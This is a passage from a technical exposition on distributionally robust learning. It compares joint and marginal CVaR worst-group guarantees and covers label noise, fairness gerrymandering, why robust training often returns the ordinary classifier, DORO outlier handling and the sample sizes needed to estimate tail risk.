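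Duchi and colleagues write that the joint value is greater than the marginal one unless the label is a deterministic function of the input. The two values are equal when the label is deterministic, because each input then has only one possible loss, but they can also be equal when labels are random. Suppose half of the inputs have a loss of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the other half have a loss of 3 or 5 with equal chance. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of the losses are the 3s and 5s, which all come from the worst half of the inputs, so the joint and marginal values are both 4. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the worst quarter of the losses are all 5s, so the joint value is 5, while the marginal value is still 4.

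The difference can be traced to individual inputs. In the CVaR formula, the joint version averages the excess $(\ell - \eta)_+$ over labels, while the marginal version averages the loss over labels before taking the excess. For an input $x$, the two differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+ \mid x] - (\mu(x)-\eta)_+ = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+ \mid x],\; \mathbb{E}[(\eta-\ell)_+ \mid x]\big\}.$$

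The right side is the smaller of the average excess above the threshold and the average shortfall below it, so it is zero unless the input has losses both above and below the threshold. At a threshold of 4, the inputs with losses of 3 or 5 have an average excess and an average shortfall of 0.5 each. These inputs are half of the population, so at $\alpha = 0.25$ the formula gives a difference of $0.5 \cdot 0.5 / 0.25 = 1$, which is the whole gap between 5 and 4.

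A difference of this form, the average of a function minus the function of the average, is a *Jensen gap*. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle*, split the total gap into the gap between the cell averages and the average gap within the cells. If each input is a cell, the joint formula at a fixed threshold includes both parts, and the marginal formula leaves out the part within inputs. That part comes from randomness in the labels that the inputs cannot predict. But the two formulas usually have different best thresholds, so the difference between them at one threshold need not equal the difference between their final values.

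### Five per cent label noise

For a yes-or-no error, the worst group in the joint sense collects the mistakes, as in the earlier example of 200 mistakes among 10,000 people. Its error rate is therefore the overall rate $p$ divided by $\alpha$, up to a limit of 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; p/\alpha\}.$$

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this formula for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy has an error rate of 100% on the tenth of examples where it does worst. A classifier with a higher average error therefore never has a lower joint error.

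Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of error at every input because 5% of labels are wrong at random. Every group of inputs then has an expected error rate of 5%, so the marginal value is 5% at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the joint value is 100%, because the mislabeled examples make up 5% of the population, which is a large enough group, and the classifier errs on all of them.

A second classifier also has a 5% average error rate, but its error rate is 2% on nine tenths of the inputs and 32% on the other tenth. The two classifiers have identical joint values, even though the first errs equally often on all inputs and the second does much worse on a recognisable group.

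| Minimum group size $\alpha$ | Joint value, both classifiers | Marginal value, errors spread evenly | Marginal value, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 5% | 32% |

The evenly spread errors also show why the condition about exact ties with the threshold matters. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the joint threshold is 0 because fewer than a tenth of the losses are above 0. No loss is below 0, so no input has losses on both sides of the threshold. The two values still differ (50% and 5%) because every input can have a loss above the threshold, and all inputs together make up far more than a tenth of the population.

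### A regression with a quiet minority

Numerical losses are less extreme, and Duchi and colleagues illustrate them with a regression that has one input and one parameter. A person belongs to the left group with probability 0.15 and otherwise to the right group. In the left group, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is exactly $|x|$. In the right group, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is $|x|$ plus standard normal noise. The model predicts $\theta x$, a straight line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label. No line fits both groups, because the left group's labels lie on the line with $\theta = -1$ and the right group's labels scatter around the line with $\theta = 1$.

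At distance $u$ from zero, the loss of a left input is $(1+\theta)u$ for any $\theta$ above −1. The average over the left group is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1+\theta}{2}.$$

On the right, the loss is $|\varepsilon + (1-\theta)u|$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Its expected value at a fixed input is $g((1-\theta)u)$, with

$$g(c) = 2\varphi(c) + c\,(2\Phi(c)-1),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Averaging over $u$ and writing $b = 1-\theta$ gives

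$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \varphi(b) + \frac{1+b^2}{2b}\,(2\Phi(b)-1).$$

As $\theta$ approaches 1, this tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, the part of the loss that is due to noise alone.

Duchi and colleagues place the model with the best uniform performance near $\theta = 0$, where they say the two groups have similar losses. At that point, the formulas give average losses of 0.50 on the left and 0.92 on the right. Since $L$ rises with $\theta$ while $\mathcal{R}$ falls until $\theta = 1$, the larger of the two is lowest where they cross, at $\theta \approx 0.63$, where both groups have an average loss of 0.82. Without noise, the averages would be $(1+\theta)/2$ and $(1-\theta)/2$ and would cross at exactly 0, which may be the source of the paper's value.

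The paper also gives $\theta = 1$ as the solution of ordinary training, but the population average risk is lowest at about 0.66. The right group's loss is nearly flat around its minimum at $\theta = 1$, so lowering $\theta$ slightly from there barely raises it, while the left group's loss falls at a rate of one half. Even a small minority therefore moves the average-risk solution below 1. In this example, ordinary training comes close to equalizing the groups without any robust objective.

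The table shows the losses for six values of $\theta$, with the three guarantees evaluated at $\alpha = 0.15$.

| $\theta$ | Why this value | Left group | Right group | Everyone | Worst 15% of inputs (marginal) | Worst 15% of losses (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper's best uniform model | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 0.375 | Lowest marginal value | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
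| 0.63 | Equal group averages | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.66 | Lowest average risk | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| 0.73 | Lowest joint value | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| 1 | Paper's ordinary solution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.89 |

When $Z$ is the side a person is on, equalizing the two group averages is the same as minimizing the attribute-based guarantee. At $\alpha = 0.15$, the worst subpopulation defined by side is either the whole left group or part of the right group, so $\mathcal{W}^Z_\alpha$ is the larger of $L$ and $\mathcal{R}$.

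The marginal guarantee allows more groups, because inputs on the same side can have very different expected losses. A left input near zero has almost no loss, while one at −1 has a loss of $1+\theta$. The worst 15% of inputs is therefore never the left group, although that group is also 15% of the population. At $\theta = 0.375$, the worst 15% consists of the left inputs more than about two thirds of the way from zero and the right inputs beyond about 0.88. Two thirds of this tail is on the right, which makes 0.375 the best value. A small increase in $\theta$ raises the loss of the left inputs in the tail at an average rate of about 0.83 and lowers that of the right inputs at about 0.42, so the effects cancel when the tail has twice as many people from the right.

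For smaller $\alpha$, the marginal tail is confined to inputs near −1 and 1. In the limit, only the expected losses at those two points matter. These are $1+\theta$ and $g(1-\theta)$, which both equal about 1.10 at $\theta \approx 0.10$. Of the criteria considered here, this one has the solution closest to the paper's $\theta = 0$.

The joint tail consists mostly of people with large noise. At $\theta = 0.73$, the threshold is about 1.46, and five sixths of the tail are members of the right group whose labels happened to fall far from the line. At $\theta = 0$, the threshold is 1.57 and the tail contains nobody from the left group, where no loss exceeds 1. The lowest joint value, 1.86, is more than twice the average loss of either group at the same $\theta$. The joint value also barely distinguishes between models, since it stays between 1.86 and 1.89 for every $\theta$ from 0.63 to 1.

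Averaging over labels removes the luck of each person's own draw, so that luck does not affect the worst group selected by conditional risk. Differences in noise between inputs still do, although Duchi and colleagues say that the noise level has no effect. Noise gives every right input an expected loss of at least 0.80, whatever the model, so inputs from the right fill much of the marginal tail. A modeller who wants to protect the left group specifically would have to name the side as an attribute, which requires knowing that it matters.

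### Groups drawn after the outcome

The choice of attributes can fail in two opposite ways, and *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* discusses both. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only the black men and white women. Checking race or gender alone finds no difference, because the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. The paper calls this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a party.

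If a rejection counts as a loss of 1, the worst-group value is 0.5 at every $\alpha$ when $Z$ is race alone or gender alone. When $Z$ contains both, the value is 1 for every $\alpha$ up to 0.5. Similarly, in the warfarin data of Li and colleagues, errors in the predicted dose vary considerably across combinations of age and race, and separate breakdowns by age and by race do not reveal this variation. These examples favour a richer $Z$.

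Allowing every group causes the opposite failure. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could then accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it misclassified, and they compare this to overfitting. They instead consider a large but structured collection of groups, such as those defined by simple rules on the protected attributes. If the collection is not too complex in a technical sense, a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for all its groups at once.

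The joint guarantee includes exactly the group that Kearns and colleagues rule out. Duchi and colleagues also call this problem gerrymandering, and they distinguish groups with high *observed* loss, which may result from chance, from groups with high *expected* loss. The marginal guarantee covers only groups that someone could describe before seeing the labels. It is still much broader than the structured collections, because any set of inputs qualifies, however complicated its boundary. This breadth makes the guarantee hard to estimate.

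Zhai and colleagues, in *DORO*, keep outliers such as mislabelled records out of the tail by discarding a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the highest losses, before computing it. With evenly spread errors, discarding 5% would change the joint value at $\alpha = 0.05$ from 100% to 0%. That is correct if the labels were recorded wrongly and the classifier was right, but if the outcomes really are random and 5% of people do suffer a wrong decision, 0% is too low for every group. The modeller cannot tell which is the case from the losses alone, and has to choose the fraction without knowing the true level of noise.

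### What the joint guarantee has in its favour

The joint guarantee needs no assumption about how labels arise. The previous section described patients with identical records, half of whom have an undiagnosed illness. If the ill patients have worse outcomes than the model predicts, their average loss can be higher than the conditional risk at their record. The joint guarantee covers them as a group if they make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, but the marginal guarantee does not, because their labels are distributed differently from those of all patients with that record.

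It is also easy to compute for a trained model by sorting the losses in a sample and averaging the largest ones, whereas the marginal version first requires an estimate of $\mu(x)$.

The joint value is never below the others, so a low joint value shows that the model performs well on all three kinds of group. A high one does not establish that any recognisable group is badly served. The test is very demanding when each prediction is simply right or wrong. To keep the joint error at 8% or less for groups that make up a tenth of the population, the model's average error must be 0.8% or less.

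Löhr and colleagues prefer the joint version for a different reason. They compare it with a tail average computed at each input and then averaged over inputs, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell \mid X)]$. In medicine, this average could let small errors for most patients offset large errors for a few. They argue that in safety-critical uses, large errors should be rare in the population as a whole, wherever they come from. The joint value is an upper bound on this average as well, because the joint definition includes groups that have the same mix of inputs as the population but labels that give higher losses.

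The joint version does not distinguish between high losses spread over many inputs and high losses concentrated on one that the model systematically gets wrong. Löhr and colleagues regard this as an advantage, while Duchi and colleagues regard it as the main defect. They disagree about what the guarantee is for. A hospital that wants to limit the number of patients who come to serious harm has reason to count every bad outcome, including those due to bad luck. If it wants to find out whether the model fails a particular kind of patient, it has to separate bad luck from predictable error. The joint value cannot separate them, as it was the same for the classifier with evenly spread errors and the one that failed on a tenth of the inputs.

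## Why worst-group training can return the ordinary classifier

When each prediction is either right or wrong, the joint worst-group error depends only on the average error. An optimizer that solved the worst-group problem perfectly could therefore return the same classifier as ordinary training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a large family of reweightings.

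### The theorem and its proof

Hu and colleagues let the data distribution shift to any distribution whose density ratio $r(x,y)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)] \le \delta,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ and $\delta > 0$ sets the size of the allowed shift. Measures of distance of this kind are *f-divergences*, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square ball. The ratio may vary with input and label in any way, so the shifts are joint ones. The loss is the 0-or-1 loss, and each classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average error and $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ the highest error over the allowed shifts. For any two classifiers with $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$,

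$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$, every classifier with at least as high an average error also has a worst-case error of 1. Both statements also hold on a sample, so a classifier with the fewest training errors also minimizes the worst-case error on the training data. The theorem holds for any type of model and any label noise.

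The proof replaces each misclassified example's ratio with the average over all misclassified examples, and does the same for the correctly classified ones. This leaves the error rate under the shift unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. The worst case therefore uses only two weights, one for mistakes and one for correct answers, and depends on the classifier only through its share of mistakes $p$. A larger $p$ means less reweighting is needed to reach a given error rate, so the worst-case error rate rises with $p$ until it reaches 1.

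For CVaR, Zhai and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Boosted CVaR Classification* from the formula $\min\{1, p/\alpha\}$. For two classifiers with $p_1 < p_2$,

$$p_1 < \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \min\{1, p_1/\alpha\} < \min\{1, p_2/\alpha\},$$
$$p_1 \ge \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; \min\{1, p_1/\alpha\} = \min\{1, p_2/\alpha\} = 1.$$

In the flat region, every classifier has the same objective value. If the best available classifier makes mistakes on 12% of people and $\alpha = 0.1$, it has a joint worst-group error of 100%, the same as a classifier that is wrong half the time. Outside the flat region, choosing the trained classifier with the lowest joint worst-group error on held-out data means choosing the one that is most accurate on average.

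Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, confirm that every solution of ordinary training also minimizes the worst-case error on the sample, and that additional solutions appear only when the worst-case error reaches 1. They also work out how the average error maps to the worst-case error. For the smallest chi-square ball that covers groups of size $\alpha$, their formula becomes

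$$p + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,p(1-p)} \quad\text{for } p < \alpha, \qquad 1 \text{ for } p \ge \alpha.$$

| Average error | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Smallest chi-square ball at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The chi-square worst-case error rises most steeply when the average error is near zero, so the average error must be very low to bring the worst case down. When some classifier in the model class makes no mistakes, halving the target for the average error takes about twice as much data, while halving the target for the chi-square worst case takes about four times as much. Robust training has no real advantage in meeting the worst-case target, because Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that ordinary training comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate any method can guarantee.

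### What logistic loss changes

The yes-or-no error is flat almost everywhere, so an optimizer can't tell which direction reduces it. Engineers therefore train with a smoother *surrogate loss*, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size grows with the classifier's confidence. A wrong answer has a loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a very confident wrong answer has a much higher one. With this loss, the worst tenth of the losses depends on how confident the classifier is in its mistakes as well as how many it makes, so minimizing it usually gives a different model from ordinary training.

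Hu and colleagues describe exactly how robust training differs from ordinary training for models that output a single number. Any stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that magnifies the gradients of high-loss examples. For CVaR, the threshold formula gives this steeper loss as $(\ell-\eta)_+/\alpha$, where $\eta$ is the best threshold. Examples with losses below $\eta$ therefore have no influence on the fit, and the gradients of the rest are multiplied by $1/\alpha$.

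Minimizing a steeper loss still fits the model to the training distribution. Hu and colleagues show that if training could choose any function and knew $P$ exactly, at least one robust solution would agree with the *Bayes classifier*, which predicts the most probable label at each input and has the lowest possible average error. With a limited model, robust and ordinary training can give different classifiers, but the robust one can have a higher worst-group error rate.

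Suppose model A gets 20 of 1,000 examples wrong, each with a logistic loss of 6, and has a loss of 0.1 on the others. Model B gets 60 wrong, each with a loss of 1.5, and has a loss of 0.2 on the others. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the tail average is 1.28 for A and 0.98 for B, so robust training selects B. But the joint worst-group error is 20% for A and 60% for B, because a group of 100 could contain all of a model's mistakes.

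Hu and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained linear classifiers on standard datasets with cross-entropy, the usual extension of logistic loss to several classes, and allowed shifts within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence. In all twelve comparisons the robust classifier had a higher average test error than the ordinary one, though sometimes only slightly. At their radius the worst-case error reaches 100% only when the average error is about 61%, far above any they measured, so by the theorem the robust classifier also had the higher worst-case error. It did have the lowest worst-case surrogate loss.

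A particular group can do better even when the joint error rises. In the *DORO* experiments of Zhai and colleagues on photographs of faces, CVaR training raised the average error from 5% to 17%, which raises the joint worst-group error at $\alpha = 0.1$ from 50% to 100%. Yet accuracy on the worst of 16 named groups rose from 54% to 66%. The joint worst group need not resemble any of the 16. The experimenters had help from group labels in the validation data, which they used to choose the settings.

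### Classifiers that answer at random

A randomized classifier chooses its answer partly by chance, so its expected loss for each person is an error probability, anywhere between 0 and 1. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers that are each right on 90% of examples, with at least four right on every example. Each alone has a CVaR of 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction keeps the average error at 10%, but no example has an error probability above 20%, so the CVaR falls to 20%.

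At the same average error $p$, randomizing can never raise the CVaR. The average error probability over any share $\alpha$ of people is at most $\min(1, p/\alpha)$, and a deterministic classifier's CVaR always equals this bound.

The example exaggerates the benefit of randomizing, because a majority vote of the five classifiers would always be right without it. Randomizing is more useful when no fixed answer is right for everybody. Suppose a tenth of loan applicants have identical records and half of them will repay. Any fixed answer is wrong for half of them, or 5% of the population, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 100%. Flipping a coin for each of these applicants gives each a 50% chance of error, which lowers the CVaR to 50%.

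To find a good mixture, Zhai and colleagues use *boosting*, which trains classifiers in rounds and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. They show that the mixture with the lowest CVaR solves a variant of an established boosting problem. In each round the algorithm finds weights, capped at $1/(\alpha n)$, on which all the existing classifiers do badly, and then trains a new classifier on those weights. If the new classifier's weighted error is always at most $g$, the CVaR of the final mixture on the training data is at most $g + \delta$ after

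$$\max\left\{\frac{32}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha},\; \frac{8}{\delta}\right\}$$

rounds. For $\delta = \alpha = 0.1$ that is about 7,400 classifiers. The experiments used 50 or 100 and a faster variant of the algorithm, and at small $\alpha$ still had a much lower tail error on test data than ordinary training. For a large $\alpha$ the algorithm put almost all the weight on the ordinary classifier.

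This guarantee covers only groups that are fixed before the random draw. In the example of the five classifiers, a tenth of people still receive a wrong answer, and after the draw those people form a group with an error rate of 100%. Randomizing changes who receives the wrong answers but does not reduce their number. Zhai and colleagues also note that a person refused a credit card could reapply until the classifier happened to approve, and that the mixtures lowered accuracy for the majority.

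### Groups that depend only on inputs

The marginal guarantee can have a similar effect without any randomness in the classifier, because the conditional risk $\mu(x)$ is an error probability over the labels. In the earlier comparison of evenly spread and concentrated errors, if the second classifier's error rate on its worst tenth of inputs falls from 32% to 30%, its average error falls from 5% to 4.8%. Ordinary training and the joint criterion would then both select the second classifier. Minimizing the marginal value at $\alpha = 0.1$ would still select the one with evenly spread errors, because its value is 5% and the second classifier's is 30%.

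This requires two conditions. The first is that labels vary for a given input. If each input has only one possible label, a deterministic classifier has the same marginal and joint values, so restricting groups to inputs changes nothing for a task such as recognizing birds in clear photographs. Defining groups by coarser attributes such as age and race can still make a difference in such tasks, because an average over many inputs can take any value between 0 and 1.

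The model class must also be limited. The Bayes classifier has the lowest $\mu(x)$ at every input, so it has the lowest average error over every group of inputs. If ordinary training could find it, the marginal criterion could not improve on it.

### Limits on which shifts are possible

Hu and colleagues trace their negative result to the freedom to give each example its own weight. They propose that the user sort the training data into categories, such as the place where someone collected each example, and assume that only the shares of the categories can change. All examples in a category then have the same weight. For $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ and a small enough $\delta$, the worst-case error becomes

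$$R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ and $R_z$ is the error rate inside it. Classifiers with the same average error can now have different values, because the second term grows as the errors become more uneven across categories.

With label classes as categories, this method reduced the worst-case error on the Adult dataset from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On Satimage, the worst-case error hardly changed (39.5% and 39.6%), while the average error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%. The method also requires the category of every training example, which is missing when groups are unknown.

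Recent theory has the same requirement. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) takes CVaR over the average losses of subgroups instead of over single examples. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the subgroup with the highest risk, so the objective no longer just picks out misclassified examples. The subgroups in its experiments are the label classes, and the bounds become looser as $\alpha$ falls. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) avoids group labels by minimizing the worst-case error over distributions that resemble the training sample, as measured by the simple rules that the boosting method combines. This makes the problem convex, but the set of distributions has no minimum group size, so the result does not bound the error of every group of size $\alpha$.

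### When every training loss is near zero

Large models can fit their training data almost perfectly. If the average training loss is zero, so is the tail average. All reweightings of the sample then have the same minimum, so the outcome depends on which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study every method that gives each training example a weight, possibly a changing one, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. This includes ordinary training, CVaR training and group DRO. For a linear model with squared loss, one step is

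$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \gamma \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\, x_i\,\big(\langle\theta^{(t)}, x_i\rangle - y_i\big),$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\gamma$ is the step size. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to $\theta$, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the model has more parameters than there are examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters that these steps can reach fits every label. Any weighting whose training loss goes to zero ends there, including CVaR. In a test on six images of handwritten digits with 784 parameters, ordinary training, balanced weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

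They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, whose predictions approach those of ordinary training as the width grows. With logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin on its closest training example, whatever the weights, as long as every weight stays above zero. CVaR training can violate this condition because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail.

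Penalizing large changes in the parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to prevent the model from fitting the training data closely. When the training loss of a wide network with squared loss stays below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. On the six digits, the three methods still agreed with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 they differed and the training loss stayed above zero.

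The theory applies only to linear models and extremely wide networks, and it doesn't cover training that stops early. Stopping early lets robust methods beat ordinary training on some easy tasks. As possible remedies, Zhai and colleagues suggest more data, better starting points from pretraining, or a loss that falls more slowly than the logistic loss at large margins. Such a loss makes the final direction of a linear classifier depend on the weights given to the training examples.

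### Mislabelled examples in the tail

A model that cannot fit everything has the opposite problem, because its highest-loss examples may include many that it ought to get wrong. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues show this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square training had lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even though their training losses fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone, after which both robust methods were stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random made the robust methods much worse again but barely affected ordinary training.

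DORO assumes that the training distribution is a blend,

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\tilde{P},$$

where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ consists of outliers. This is the definition of a subpopulation again, with the clean data as a group of size $1-\varepsilon$. DORO takes the group of that size for which the worst-case loss is lowest, which leaves out the highest losses, and computes the worst-case loss inside it. In practice it sorts the losses in each batch, discards the top $\varepsilon$ share, finds the best threshold for the rest and takes a gradient step. With a batch of 200, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it ignores the two highest losses and trains on about the next twenty. An example that it discards now may return later if the model's loss on it falls.

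The current loss is the only evidence that an example is an outlier, so the guarantee is weaker than CVaR's. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the true share of outliers and the mean squared loss is at most $\sigma^2$ for every model, then every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ of the clean data has an expected loss of at most

$$\max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}(\theta; P_{\text{train}}),\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

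where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the value after discarding. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$ the second term is about 3, which is no use for an error rate. Lowering it to 0.1 would require at most one outlier in 90,000 examples.

Some loss of accuracy from outliers is unavoidable. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the only assumption is that the mean squared loss is bounded, no method can guarantee a CVaR on clean data closer than about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the best possible, up to a constant factor, and that DORO achieves this rate. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves an error bound with the same $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ dependence for its own estimator, which caps extreme losses and takes the median of averages over blocks of data, and shows that the error also grows as $1/\alpha$. This estimator is impractical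 for models with many parameters. The paper also constructs an example in which changing a single observation can make the model with the higher true CVaR appear better on a sample, and the probability of this shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. The example requires losses with infinite variance, so it does not apply to error rates.

Discarding doesn't remove the collapse either. For yes-or-no errors with $p > \varepsilon$, the DORO value is

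$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p-\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha}\right\},$$

which still rises with the average error, so the ordinary classifier remains a minimizer.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also risky for small groups. On the face photographs, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and fell at larger values. The smallest named group there has about 0.8% of the examples. Several of the experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at which DORO could discard that entire group if the model did badly on all of it.

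## How much data the joint guarantee needs

The average of the largest fraction $\alpha$ of the losses in a sample estimates the joint worst-group value, but when $\alpha$ is small the estimate can be far off even if the sample is fairly large. For losses with a known maximum, accuracy depends on $\alpha n$, the number of examples in the tail, and no estimator can avoid this dependence.

### Estimating the value for one model

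Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 and the error rate $p$ is at most $\alpha$, so that the joint value is $p/\alpha$. A proof in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* compares two classifiers whose error rates are close to each other and to $\alpha/2$:

$$p_0 = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad p_1 = \frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{1}{8}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}}.$$

Their joint values differ by $1/(8\sqrt{\alpha n})$. An estimator that always came within half of that difference would reveal which classifier had produced the sample, so it is enough to show that nobody can tell reliably. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence data provide for one distribution over another, and it adds up over independent examples. For one example it is at most the squared difference between the error rates, which is $\alpha/(64n)$, divided by the variance of a single loss under the second classifier.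 If $\alpha n \ge 1$, that variance is at least $3\alpha/16$, so the total for all $n$ examples is at most

$$n \cdot \frac{\alpha}{64n} \cdot \frac{16}{3\alpha} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most $\sqrt{1/24} \approx 0.20$ between the two classifiers. Any rule for guessing which of the two it is must be wrong at least 39% of the time for one of them. So for any estimator, there is a classifier for which it misses the joint value by at least $1/(16\sqrt{\alpha n})$ with probability at least 39%.

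With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the two classifiers make about 500 and 504 mistakes on average, but either count typically varies by about 22 by chance. The error rates differ by 0.04 percentage points, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives a difference of 0.4 points in joint value.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proves a matching upper bound for the simple method of averaging the largest losses. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, the estimate is within

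$$C M \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{u}{\alpha n}}\right\}$$

of the true value with a probability of at least $1 - 4e^{-u}$, for any $u \ge 1$ and some fixed constant $C$. Dividing by $\alpha$ in the CVaR formula might suggest an error of $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$, which would be much worse. But at the best threshold, the average excess over the threshold is at most $\alpha M$, because most examples have no excess. Each excess lies between 0 and $M$, so its variance is at most $M$ times its average, or $\alpha M^2$. The sample average of the excess therefore has a standard deviation of at most $M\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, and dividing that by $\alpha$ gives $M/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Most of the remaining work in the proof deals with the threshold, since the best one for the sample differs from the best one for the population.

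The table gives the sample sizes needed to estimate the joint value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, for losses between 0 and 1. The second column is a normal approximation for a classifier with an error rate of $\alpha/2$. The last column uses an explicit bound from *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that holds for every distribution of losses in that range.

| Minimum group size $\alpha$ | Examples needed, error rate $\alpha/2$ | Of which in the tail | Examples that always suffice |
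|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,150 | 576 | 12,900 |
| 0.1 | 7,300 | 730 | 64,500 |
| 0.01 | 76,400 | 764 | 645,000 |

Estimating an ordinary error rate to the same accuracy takes fewer than 400 examples. The sample sizes in the two columns differ by a factor of about ten because the general bound has loose constants, but both grow roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

The estimate is also too optimistic on average. The sample version of the CVaR formula uses the threshold that minimizes the expression on that sample, and the average of these minima cannot exceed the true minimum. For example, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a joint value of 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$. In samples of 1,000, the estimate averages about 96%, because a sample with fewer than 100 mistakes lowers it and a sample with more cannot raise it above 100%.

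If $\alpha n$ is below 1, the sample provides very little information about the joint value. With 50 examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, a classifier with an error rate of 1% has a joint value of 100%, but it makes no mistakes in 61% of samples. A classifier with an error rate of 0.5% has a joint value of 50% and makes no mistakes in 78% of samples.

### Larger sets of shifts

CVaR caps the density ratio $L$ at $1/\alpha$ for everybody. Duchi and Namkoong study sets of shifts that let a few people have much higher ratios. They measure the size of a shift by $\mathbb{E}_P[f_k(L)]$, where

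$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}, \qquad k > 1,$$

and allow every shift of size at most $\rho$. At $k=2$ this is the chi-square ball with the factor of one half. By the argument used earlier for that ball, the smallest radius that covers every group of size $\alpha$ is $\rho = (\alpha^{1-k}-1)/(k(k-1))$. With this radius, the condition on a shifted distribution $Q$ simplifies to

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[L^{k-1}]\right)^{1/(k-1)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

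At $k=2$, the average ratio among the group's members must be at most $1/\alpha$, although individual ratios may exceed it. As $k$ rises, the condition approaches CVaR's cap on every ratio. As $k$ falls towards 1, the set grows.

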